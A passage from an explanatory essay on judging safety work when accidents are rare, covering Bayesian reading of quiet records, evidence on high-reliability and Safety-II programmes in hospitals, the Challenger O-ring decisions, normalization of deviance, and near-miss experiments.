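| **B:** the danger is real and the team controls it | 1% | 20% | 0.904 | 45% |
| **C:** the danger is real and the team's work is useless | 20% | 20% | 0.107 | 5% |

The probability of ten quiet years is the probability of one quiet year raised to the tenth power, so for B it is $0.99^{10}$, or 0.904. Because the explanations started out equally likely, the manager can divide each of these probabilities by their sum, 2.002, to find how likely each explanation is now.

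The record nearly rules out C, but C could still be true. About 11 in every 100 plants with a real danger and a useless safety team would go a decade without an accident by luck. A researcher who picked plants for their clean records would include some of these.

But the record is only weak evidence for A over B. A quiet decade is only about 1.1 times as likely if the danger is negligible as if the team is controlling a real one. If these were the only two possibilities, the manager would need about 325 quiet years to be 95% sure of A.

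Which explanation is correct matters if the manager is thinking of disbanding the team. Disbanding it would leave the chance of an accident in the next ten years at about 1% under A, but raise it from about 10% to 89% under B. Averaged over all three explanations, the chance rises from about 10% to 46%.

People who start with different beliefs will also tend to keep them. Suppose the plant's accountant starts out 90% sure of A and its chief engineer 90% sure of B, and each splits the remaining 10% equally between the other two explanations. After ten quiet years, the accountant is about 95% sure of A and the engineer about 94% sure of B. The same record has made both more confident, mainly because it counts against C.

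The accountant still gives B a probability of nearly 5%, so by her estimate, disbanding the team adds about four percentage points to the chance of an accident over the next decade. If an accident would cost $1 billion, the team is worth up to about $38 million over that time, even though she thinks it is probably unnecessary.

### Evidence that the danger was real

If the safety team tells the manager that its work prevented an accident, it needs evidence too. The quiet decade is only slightly more likely under A than under B, so it is not enough by itself to justify believing the team. The team needs evidence other than the absence of accidents.

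The team could test the plant's defences, for example by raising the pressure on a test rig to see whether a relief valve opens. A successful test is evidence against C, but it may do little to distinguish A from B, because a valve can work in a plant where the pressure never rises. A more useful test compares what happens with and without the defence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work by Terrosi and colleagues, who recorded simulated runs of a vehicle controller and replayed them with a safety monitor switched on. If a run ends in a crash only when the monitor is off, that is evidence that the danger exists and that the defence works, provided the simulation is realistic.

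Precursor events, which are early steps towards an accident such as pressure surges or leaks, are another source of evidence. They should be fairly common if B is true and much rarer if A is true. Since they happen more often than accidents, the plant can collect useful numbers in months instead of centuries. But it is hard to know how often a precursor would have led to an accident, and people often misread near misses. A fall in the number of precursors can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims for self-driving cars on a falling rate of take-overs by human drivers. The rate might fall because the cars have improved or because the drivers have started to trust them too much.

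A comparison with unprotected plants would be more direct. Suppose five similar plants have no safety team. Together they would have about one accident a year if B is true, but only about one every 200 years if A is true. The manager could therefore learn more from a few years at those plants than from a lifetime at her own.

Waymo's data show how much a comparison can add, although the company compares its cars with human drivers, not with cars that lack protection. By the company's figures, its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. Waymo's cars were clearly not just driving on safe roads, because other people were being badly hurt there at a known rate.

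Such comparisons depend on how similar the two groups are. Waymo adjusted the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but could not adjust it for the time of day. Analysts have raised other limits, including that severe crashes are few and that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Critics also want more independent evaluations. But with 58 crashes expected and three observed, only a very large mismatch between the groups would explain the whole difference.

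The strongest evidence for the safety team would be a record of dangers it had stopped. Without the team, the chance of at least one accident during the decade would have been 89% under B and about 1% under A. One well-documented case in which the team stopped an accident would therefore favour B by roughly 90 to 1, far more than the decade without accidents favours either A or B.

Documenting such a case is hard because it requires showing what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can brake a self-driving car. If the monitor lets the car continue, analysts can usually see from what follows whether that was right. If it brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Analysts have to use data from before the braking to reconstruct what the car and other road users would have done without it.

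The difference between necessary and unnecessary braking can be small. In an invented log from Salako and Muhammad, the monitor brakes when the car is 23.1 metres from another vehicle and closing at 7.5 metres a second, and the analysts judge the braking necessary. It brakes again at 22.4 metres, closing at 7.3 metres a second, and this time they judge the braking unnecessary. A log that recorded only "braked, no crash" would make both look like successes. The reconstruction depends on a model of how people drive, so it may be wrong.

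An empty log is harder to interpret. If the team would have logged every danger it stopped, ten years without an entry would be strong evidence against B. But some prevention leaves nothing to record. In a hospital where tubes for different uses have incompatible connectors, nobody can list the wrong connections this prevented. The hospital would need evidence from elsewhere, such as how often wrong connections harm patients in hospitals with universal connectors.

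### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the period in the record. The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty thousand accident-free trials on one calm afternoon would be little evidence of safety in a storm.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving is needed after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to satisfy the engineers there, and the company now wants to use it in a second city. If the engineers are 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, they need about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million, more than they needed in the first city. This odd result arises because the calculation carries over their confidence in the car's design only through their belief that the second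 city is no more dangerous. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the same city.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a milder change, in which the same car goes from winter to summer driving in one city. Summer has fewer dangerous situations, and the engineers are 90% sure the car is at least as safe then as in winter. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

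*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets a stricter standard, under which testing supports a claim about reliability only if it used the same version of the software. By that standard, Waymo could not count all of its 271 million miles as evidence for its current release. Discarding the miles driven on earlier versions seems wasteful, but counting them in full would assume that no update had introduced a new fault.

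The chemical plant has the same problem if it replaced its main process two years ago. If only the last two of its ten years without an accident are evidence about how it works now, the probability that the danger is real and the team useless goes back up from 5% to about 24%.

Disbanding the safety team is also a change in conditions, but three years without an accident afterward would not show that the team was unnecessary. If B is true and the team had been controlling a real danger, the chance of an accident without the team is 20% a year, which leaves a 51% chance of getting through three years without one. Starting from the probabilities in the table, the manager should still give B a probability of about 31% after those three years.

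## Whether high-reliability and Safety-II practices reduce harm

Hospitals have spent about twenty years copying practices that the Berkeley group saw on aircraft carriers, and more recently some have tried Hollnagel's ideas. They are a good place to test whether these practices reduce harm, because there are thousands of hospitals and, unlike carriers, they harm people often enough for researchers to count the cases. Between 3% and 16% of hospital patients suffer harm from their care, according to figures cited in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025).

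### The problem with studying the best performers

The original case studies can't settle whether high-reliability practices reduce harm because, as Roberts acknowledged, the researchers started with organizations they already believed to be reliable. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome, and it can't show whether organizations with bad records follow the same practices.

The usual definition of a high-reliability organization is also circular, which helped to stall the debate with Perrow. Hopkins wrote a 2007 paper on the problem of defining these organizations. Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring the practices separately from the accident record. They can ask staff whether they follow Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles, without knowing how many accidents the staff have had, and then check whether those who do have fewer.

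Another reason hospitals need their own evidence is that their programmes extrapolate from other industries. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, wrote that no hospital had achieved consistent excellence throughout, so they took their lessons from industries such as commercial aviation and nuclear power. Even if the five principles explain an aircraft carrier's safety record, they might do little to reduce harm on a ward.

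### Nursing units that discuss their mistakes

In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) turned the five principles into a survey of nine statements, such as "We talk about mistakes and ways to learn from them", which nurses rated on a seven-point scale. About half of the nurses invited replied, 1,685 in all, from 125 units of 13 American Catholic hospitals. For 94 of the units, the researchers counted the medication errors and patient falls that staff reported over the next six months.

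Units that scored one point higher reported about half as many medication errors and 47% fewer falls, after adjustment for staffing, nurses' education and type of unit. But few units differed by a full point. In a follow-up study of 78 units, the standard deviation was about a third of a point. A unit that far above average would have reported roughly a fifth fewer errors and falls.

This design avoids the circularity, since the researchers measured the practices before the outcomes and included units with poor records. But it can't show that the practices caused the difference, because a unit with an excellent manager might discuss its mistakes more and, for unrelated reasons, also make fewer of them.

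The outcome is also a count of reports, and staff don't report most errors. The follow-up, *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007), cites earlier research in which reporting systems captured only 5% to 15% of medication errors. The average unit in its sample reported 12 errors in six months. If that was 10% of the true number, the unit had 120 errors. Another unit with the same number of errors that reported only 8% of them would log fewer than ten and appear a fifth safer.

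Vogus and Sutcliffe argue that underreporting doesn't explain their result. Nurse managers rated units with more reported errors as less safe, which suggests that the reports reflect real problems. This supports their argument somewhat, although managers probably see the incident reports and may have based their ratings partly on them. A better argument is that nurses who talk openly about mistakes should report more of them, so any reporting bias would tend to hide the benefit.

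Other results from the same survey suggest that reporting does vary with the atmosphere on a unit. Nurses reported about 22% more medication errors for each extra point of trust in their manager. Trust is unlikely to cause errors, so nurses are probably more willing to report them to a manager they trust, as Edmondson found in 1996.

The same thing seems to happen with falls. *Systematic review: Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes* includes a study in which units with better teamwork recorded fewer falls, but units whose managers gave more support for safety recorded more. Three of the review's seven studies of falls found a significant link between positive attitudes and fewer falls.

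The follow-up study also bears on the debate over whether to rely on attentive staff or good design. Vogus and Sutcliffe found that a high survey score went with a larger drop in reported errors in units where most patients were on care pathways, which are standard treatment plans for particular conditions. High-scoring units that used pathways extensively reported about three fewer errors in six months than high-scoring units that didn't. If this is a real effect, standard procedures make attentive staff more useful, perhaps because nurses can more easily notice departures from a plan everyone knows.

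### High-reliability programmes

A hospital can pay for training, coaching and meetings, but it can't guarantee that these will change how people work or produce units that score well on this survey. So the programmes might not reduce harm even if the practices do.

The evidence on high-reliability programmes is thin. In 2019 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, began a national high-reliability programme. A review prepared for it, *Evidence Brief* by Veazie, Peterson and Bourne (2019), found nine studies of the effects of such programmes from the previous decade. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched for studies published from 2016 to 2025 and narrowed 3,305 records to 11 studies. One of these appears to use the same 1,685 nurses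 who answered Vogus and Sutcliffe's survey in 2003 and 2004, so it adds little independent evidence.

Only four of the 11 studies measured serious harm. The most encouraging, by Lyren and colleagues in 2017, followed a network of 32 American children's hospitals for three years while they introduced high-reliability practices. Serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. Rates of eight of nine common complications of hospital care also fell, by 9% to 71%.

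That is a large reduction in harm itself. But the study had no comparison hospitals, so it can't separate the effect of high-reliability training from anything else that improved in children's hospitals over those years. Hospitals that join a safety network are also likely to be making several changes at once.

In *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) examined whether hospitals that adopted more high-reliability practices did better, using 25 hospitals from the same network. They found no significant link between a hospital's overall high-reliability score and its index of serious harm. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05), so the data are consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

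Randall and colleagues did find less harm in hospitals that scored better on safety culture, one component of the overall score (odds ratio 0.63). Safety culture might be the component that matters, but they tested each component as well as the total, which made it more likely that one would look significant by chance. Only 25 of the 95 hospitals they invited were included in the results.

The VA tried its programme at one hospital before extending it to the rest. Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues (2022) describe the pilot in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care*. From 2016 to 2018, leaders walked around the wards every day, and staff attended monthly safety forums and annual training in investigating incidents. Morales and colleagues report that safety culture scores improved and ended above the VA average. However, 232 staff answered the first survey and 1,138 answered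 the last, so the two groups may have been quite different.

Reports of minor events at the pilot hospital rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients. Reports of near misses that could have been serious fell from 104 to 42. The number of events that caused death or permanent injury didn't change significantly. In their discussion, Morales and colleagues nevertheless list the pilot among the studies that found fewer serious events, which overstates the result. They also didn't grade the quality of the studies they reviewed, so they are more confident than they should be that high-reliability practices improve patient safety.

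### The national VA programme

The national programme provides the best comparison so far. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 VA facilities that began training, leadership coaching and site assessments in 2019 with 121 other VA facilities.

Safety culture scores rose almost everywhere. The early group gained a little more on teamwork (4.87 points versus 4.41) and clearly more on openness about errors (4.95 versus 3.25). Its staff also reported more events and close calls.

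Harm did not fall along with these improvements. Morales and colleagues report that adverse events rose slightly in the early group and fell in the comparison group, and that the two groups didn't differ in serious safety events.

Morales and colleagues suggest that adverse events rose because staff were noticing and reporting more of them. That is plausible, and Edmondson's work would lead us to expect it, but it makes the programme hard to test. Fewer near-miss reports counted as a success at the pilot hospital, while more close-call reports counted as a success in the national programme, so the number of reports can't show whether the programme worked.

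The comparison may also hide a real benefit. Fifty-four of the other facilities began the programme in 2020 and the remaining 67 in 2021, so the researchers were soon comparing hospitals that had started early with hospitals that had started late. Events that cause death or permanent injury are also rare, so 18 facilities might not have had enough of them to reveal a modest improvement.

*Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury* by Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2025) examines staff injuries from lifting or moving patients at 124 VA facilities. Facilities that started the high-reliability programme in 2019 scored slightly higher for high-reliability climate than those that started later (3.83 against 3.75 on a five-point scale). Neither this score nor the length of time in the programme was significantly linked to injuries. The researchers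 had calculated that they had enough facilities to detect a difference of about 13%.

Staff injuries were less common where there were more staff for each patient, but this link disappeared after adjusting for facility size and complexity. These injuries may not be a fair test of a programme aimed mainly at patients. Still, a nurse who has to lift a heavy patient alone can hurt her back however alert she is.

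Across these studies, the programmes fairly consistently changed what staff said about safety and how much they reported. The evidence that the programmes reduce serious harm comes mostly from the children's hospitals, and the study with the best comparison group found no such reduction.

### Safety-II tools

Birkeli and colleagues reviewed tools that help health-care staff learn from work that goes well. They searched eight databases up to February 2023 and found 22 articles describing 16 tools. Five articles only proposed a tool, and the other 17 tested one, mostly by asking staff what they thought of it or whether it had helped them understand their work. They left out some related methods that others had already reviewed, including Hollnagel's technique for mapping how the parts of a job affect one another.

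Learning from Excellence is the most studied tool. Staff who see a colleague do something well file a report, much as they would for an incident. A small team reads the reports, sends them to the people praised, and looks into some of them for lessons. At a British children's intensive care unit, 93% of staff who answered a survey agreed that this could improve morale, and 87% that it could improve care. At a French children's hospital, nearly everyone liked the scheme, but none of the measured changes was statistically significant.

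Staff can like a tool that does nothing for patients, so the few studies that measure something other than staff opinion are more informative. One children's intensive care unit used excellence reports to praise good antibiotic prescribing. Its use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5%, and its use of meropenem, a powerful antibiotic, fell by 17.6%. This suggests that praise can change what doctors do, probably in a way that slows antibiotic resistance, but it doesn't show that fewer patients came to harm.

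Only one study in the review measured direct harm to patients. On an acute medical unit in Britain, staff chose a "save of the month" and worked out why care had gone well in that case. They then tried to repeat it more reliably, testing changes in daily safety briefings. The rate of cardiac arrests fell by more than half.

If the project caused that fall, it was well worth the time. But the figure compares one unit with its own past. Hospitals often start such projects after a bad spell, when the numbers would probably have improved anyway. Even if the project worked, some of the improvement may have come from the particular changes that staff tested, which they might also have found by investigating cardiac arrests.

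A Swedish neonatal unit had less success with a tool called Green Line, which resembles the daily meetings that Hollnagel described to PSNet. Staff spent five to ten minutes each afternoon discussing how they had succeeded that day. Most measures of safety culture didn't change. Staff took situations they had already resolved for granted, which made it hard to learn from them.

That finding complicates the claim by Haavik and colleagues that people who make constant adjustments know very well what they are doing. A nurse may adjust skilfully all day and have little to say about it afterwards. A manager who wants to know how the work gets done would then have to watch it, which takes a long time. Researchers who used one observation method in British hospitals spent between 60 and 104 hours watching before they interviewed anyone or analysed the results.

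### Why Safety-II is hard to test

Supporters of Safety-II acknowledge the lack of evidence. In *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, Sujan (2018) wrote that few studies provided rigorous evidence of its benefits. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (2022), which he co-wrote with Verhagen, de Vos and others, describes the same gap and tries to explain it.

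One problem is that researchers have mostly described work without changing it. They can map in detail how a ward handles its medicines, but the theory gives little guidance on what to do next. Verhagen and colleagues point out that Hollnagel's book on mapping work advises managers to "dampen" variability that is getting out of control. The established ways to do that are rules and barriers, the Safety-I methods that Safety-II was supposed to go beyond.

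Hospitals also have little time to study ordinary work. Many already struggle to investigate all their adverse events, which regulators expect them to put first. Verhagen and colleagues suggest studying ordinary work as part of existing investigations. After an error with an intravenous drip, for example, investigators could ask what was normal about the case as well as what was unusual. At the meetings where surgeons review deaths and complications, they could also discuss some operations that went as expected.

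A deeper disagreement concerns what would count as success. Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by the number of adverse events, since Safety-II is meant to strengthen abilities such as learning and responding. They propose borrowing methods from education, where teachers assess a trainee's competence partly through a portfolio of work.

Such methods would help establish whether a hospital has become better at learning, but they aren't enough to show that it has become safer. If a programme improves a hospital's ability to learn for several years and just as many patients are needlessly injured, it hasn't made them safer, even by Hollnagel's definition.

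Verhagen and colleagues also look for support in older successes. Intensive care units in Michigan greatly reduced bloodstream infections from catheters with a programme that included a checklist, a cart holding the right supplies and more authority for nurses. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the programme may have worked because each team redesigned its daily routine to fit the checklist, which would bring the written task closer to the real one. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it has the same weakness as the early high-reliability studies. In both cases, researchers start with a success and then find their favoured practice in it, so someone who favours checklists could claim the Michigan result too.

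The evidence that learning from failure reduces harm is also weak. The national reporting system for England and Wales had collected more than four million incident reports by 2018, and Sujan found little evidence that care had become safer. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018) defend incident reporting in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, but they concede that few evaluations show a convincing reduction in harm. They blame this on hospitals collecting far more reports than anyone analyses. They also doubt that hospitals unable to keep up with reports of failures could analyse the much larger number of successes.

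### Problems handled on normal flights

Airlines have better data than hospitals on how often people deal with trouble before it becomes an accident. A working group of American regulators and airline representatives reported in 2013 that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about one normal flight in five. If that share held for all 37.5 million airline flights in 2012, pilots handled malfunctions on about 7.5 million of them, or about 100,000 for each of that year's 75 accidents.

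This is strong evidence that uneventful flights involve a lot of work, as Weick said. It is much weaker evidence of how many accidents the pilots prevented, because many of the malfunctions were probably minor and would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. It also can't show that a Safety-II programme adds anything, since these pilots were dealing with malfunctions before most airlines had heard of Safety-II.

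### A trial that could decide the matter

Choosing at random which hospitals get a programme is the obvious way to find out whether it works. The VA introduced its programme in three waves and could have assigned facilities to the waves at random, which would have made those still waiting a fair comparison for those that had started.

Randomizing whole workplaces is practical. Carson-Stevens and colleagues point to PINCER, a British trial that randomized patients by workplace to test a pharmacist-led computer system for catching medication errors. The system worked, was worth its cost and later went into wider use. In 2005, another team randomized hospital units to test visits by senior executives, but the outcome they measured was nurses' attitudes to safety.

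A trial of high-reliability training would need to measure harm without relying on staff reports, because the training is meant to change what staff report. Reviewers who don't know which hospitals had the training could check a random sample of patients' records for harm. Researchers could also count deaths and laboratory-confirmed infections.

They should also give nurses a survey like Vogus and Sutcliffe's before and after the training. If harm didn't fall, the survey would help show whether the training had failed to change how people worked, or had changed it without reducing harm.

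The comparison hospitals should probably get some extra support too, because almost any programme that brings money and attention might improve care for a while. In a tougher test, they would get the same budget to spend on removing particular hazards, such as tubes with interchangeable connectors, or on hiring more nurses. A manager could then see which use of the money prevents more injuries.

The main obstacle is size. Suppose serious events happen at the rate that Lyren and colleagues found before the children's hospitals made their changes, 0.77 per 10,000 patient days. For an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need roughly this much data:

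| True reduction in serious events | Patient days in each group | Equivalent in years of a hospital with 200 occupied beds |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.6 million | 22 |
| 20% | 4.6 million | 63 |
| 10% | 19 million | 265 |

These figures are minimums, because hospitals differ and a real trial would need more data to allow for that. A trial with a few dozen hospitals in each group would still detect an effect as large as the one in the children's hospitals within a year or two. To detect a 10% reduction, the VA would have needed nearly four years of data, even if all 139 of its facilities were this large and it had split them evenly. Half of the facilities would have been waiting all that time.

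Including less severe harm would allow a far smaller trial. If 3% of patients suffer some harm, a trial could detect a 10% reduction in that rate with about 48,000 patient records in each group, before allowing for differences between hospitals. Reviewing that many records would be expensive, but probably much less so than running a programme in more than a hundred hospitals for years without knowing whether it works.

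The VA could also learn more from data it already has. *Implementation of High Reliability Organization Principles in a Nationally Integrated Healthcare System* (2026) uses an interrupted time series to compare the trend in staff turnover at each hospital before and after its programme began. Researchers could apply the same method to deaths and infections, and the staggered start dates would help them separate the programme's effects from changes that affected every hospital at once.

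## How success weakens support for safety work

A hospital could lose its safety programme even after proving that it worked, because a successful programme prevents the injuries that persuaded people to fund it. When managers see no accidents, the work begins to look unnecessary, and money and staff move to more visible problems. Safety margins shrink, but this seldom causes an accident straight away, so the cut seems harmless and the next one is easier to justify.

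Hollnagel's comparison with insurance describes one such spending decision, and the manager thinking of disbanding the chemical plant's safety team faced another. A series of small cuts can be harder to notice. Suppose a plant has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in its first year, and managers respond to each quiet year with a cut that doubles the chance. By the seventh year the chance is 6.4%, 64 times the original. Yet the plant has an 88% chance of getting through all seven years without an accident, so most managers who did this would have saved money and kept a clean record.

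### The grace period after a cut

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why sensible managers keep making such cuts. It draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, and its title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and on how capable the process is. Capability includes well-maintained machines, trained staff and up-to-date procedures. It builds up slowly when people spend time on it and wears away when they don't. Simple processes take months to improve, and complex ones can take years.

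The delay makes neglect attractive. If a crew that spends 30 hours a week on production and 10 on maintenance moves all 40 hours to production, output rises by a third at once. If capability then falls by 3% a month, output stays above its old level for about nine months. Repenning and Sterman call this kind of interval the "grace period". A manager who reviewed the decision after six months would find output still 11% up. When the crew restores maintenance, output falls first and recovers later.

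Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from the grace period. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager puts pressure on staff and gets the equivalent of six more hours of work a week from each of them. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and four from training and maintenance that staff have quietly dropped. The manager sees only the total, and concludes that people had been slacking and that pressure works. When machines start breaking down months later, the manager takes this as a reason for more pressure. Companies promote the people who rescue failing projects, and those people tend to favour others like themselves.

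In 1991, the chemicals company Du Pont spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment was available 10% to 15% less of the time. Mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. A team at the company worked out a remedy, but one member predicted that as soon as the problems declined, "people will be taken away from the effort" and the problems would return. Company-wide cost-cutting then shrank the workforce and limited the programme.

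These cases are mostly about production, where neglect eventually becomes obvious because the machines stop. Neglected safety equipment may give no such warning. A plant with a seized relief valve can produce as much as ever until the pressure rises too high and the valve fails to open.

### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as moving around in a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload is more than people will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules, so they keep discovering cheaper and easier ways to do things.

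Backup defences can hide this drift. If someone neglects one defence, nothing visible happens, because the others still work. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay under steady pressure to cut costs. How close one person is to an accident also depends on which defences others have neglected, and she usually can't see that.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The contributing factors he identified included the ship's design, equipment that added weight, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, a berth that needed a different docking procedure, and managers who pressed crews to save time. People in separate departments and companies had made these decisions at different times, each with good local reasons. In his view, if one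 particular mistake hadn't set off the accident, another probably would have.

Rasmussen developed the model partly from accident reports, so his cases are organizations that crossed the boundary. A computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. It shows that the pressures he assumed are enough to cause drift, but not how often real organizations drift or how many correct themselves in time.

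### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, a primary and a backup, and the designers had intended that hot gas would never damage either one.

Engineers first found erosion on a primary ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design was not supposed to allow any erosion, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they had time to study the damage. They found a likely cause in the putty that protected the ring, calculated how deep the gas could burn, and showed in tests that a ring with even more material missing would still seal. When later flights came back with erosion within the predicted limits, this seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the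 problem, and they came to expect the damage.

The damage then got worse. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that hot gas had blown past a primary ring. On another flight that spring, gas burned through a primary ring elsewhere in the booster and eroded its backup. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, but its managers waived it before each later flight. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) report in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that 14 of the 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last had signs of erosion on the primary rings, including nine of the final ten. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, suggested that NASA treat the issue as closed.

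One of the managers responsible for the boosters later said that NASA had come to expect erosion, so "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight". But 24 safe flights were weak evidence, because by the rule of three they could rule out only a failure rate above about one in eight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that NASA was inferring safety from the erosion, when "erosion was a clue that something was wrong".

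On the evening before the launch, the forecast was for freezing weather. Engineers at Thiokol feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to spring back and close the gap in the joint. In a teleconference with NASA, the company recommended against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch.

NASA managers challenged the evidence. The worst gas leak had followed the coldest launch, but gas had also leaked on a launch at about 24°C, so the link with temperature looked doubtful. One manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection.

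The engineers had better evidence for their warning than they realized. The people at the teleconference had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings. The commission later included the undamaged flights, counting only the type of joint that failed. Rings had been damaged on all four flights below 18°C, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The undamaged flights were the missing denominator that Hollnagel complains about.

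### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of these decisions. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, including those for granting waivers, rather than breaking them to keep to the schedule, as many people believed. She called this process the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety standards because no disaster has followed. Each decision accepted slightly more damage than the one before, and that amount became the new standard. The change was obvious only to someone who compared the last decision with the original design.

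This makes the problem harder to solve than deliberate rule-breaking. An auditor who checked whether NASA had properly approved each waiver would have found that it had. To find the problem, she would have needed to ask why NASA kept granting waivers for a part that was never supposed to erode.

Sedlar and colleagues report that insulating foam had come off the space shuttle's fuel tank on at least 30 missions before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing in 2003. Only months before the accident, NASA had downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item". They also describe research that found reports of anomalies fell before both shuttle disasters. The researchers thought staff had got used to the anomalies and stopped reporting them. Engineers may also have fixed some of them, so the fall alone is weak evidence for that explanation.

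Writers have since applied Vaughan's term to hospitals, refineries, railways and AI companies. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and found 33 papers about it in high-risk industries, excluding those that dealt only with the shuttle. The papers describe anaesthetists who disconnect monitors before a patient is fully awake, to free the operating room sooner, and train drivers who pass so many caution signals that they spend whole journeys in a state of alarm. Pressure to produce was among the most common themes, appearing in 11 of the 14 health care papers.

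The review is much better evidence that researchers find the idea useful than that it explains accidents. Most of the papers were conceptual or discussed past accidents, and 21 relied on secondary data. One person did all the coding. Sedlar and colleagues combined the themes into a model of how deviance spreads, but acknowledge that nobody has tested it and that they can't recommend specific remedies. Papers about accidents also leave out shortcuts that never hurt anyone, so researchers can't use these papers to tell dangerous departures from sensible adjustments.

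### Experiments on near misses

Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers can give people the same risk and vary only what happened before. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck, depending on the version. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

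Further experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive in conditions that could damage its wheels. Students' payoffs depended on the simulation. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, and everyone except the control group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. The people who read that paragraph chose the riskier option more often and felt the risk was lower.

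The same researchers and Matthew Cronin found a similar effect with storms. People who had come through a near miss with a flood or hurricane took fewer precautions against the next one, Newswise reported in 2011. In one study, people who learned that a house had escaped earlier storms by luck were less willing to buy flood insurance. The effect appeared among risk professionals as well as the general public.

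Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose a homeowner thinks storms of a certain strength have either a 10% or a 50% chance of flooding her house, and considers both equally likely. After one such storm leaves the house dry, she should lower her estimate for the next from 30% to about 24%. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the rover drivers, who already had the statistics. It also justifies only a small change, and none at all if the house stayed dry only because the storm turned away.

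How people respond to a near miss seems to depend on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in a 2012 paper that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). The researchers call this a "resilient" near miss, and they call one that people see as a disaster that almost happened "vulnerable". According to an article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, resilient near misses make people less careful, but vulnerable ones only return them to about the level of caution they would have had with no near miss.

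The effect has held up across several hazards, but mostly in studies by the same small team. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Dillon's overview for PreventionWeb mentions a 1998 study of hurricane evacuations that found no "cry wolf" effect, although a false alarm isn't quite the same as a near miss. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which near misses made farmers more careful and some in which near misses made them less careful. Escaping from a tractor accident may frighten farmers in a way that reading a paragraph about a rover does not.

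### The year-2000 problem

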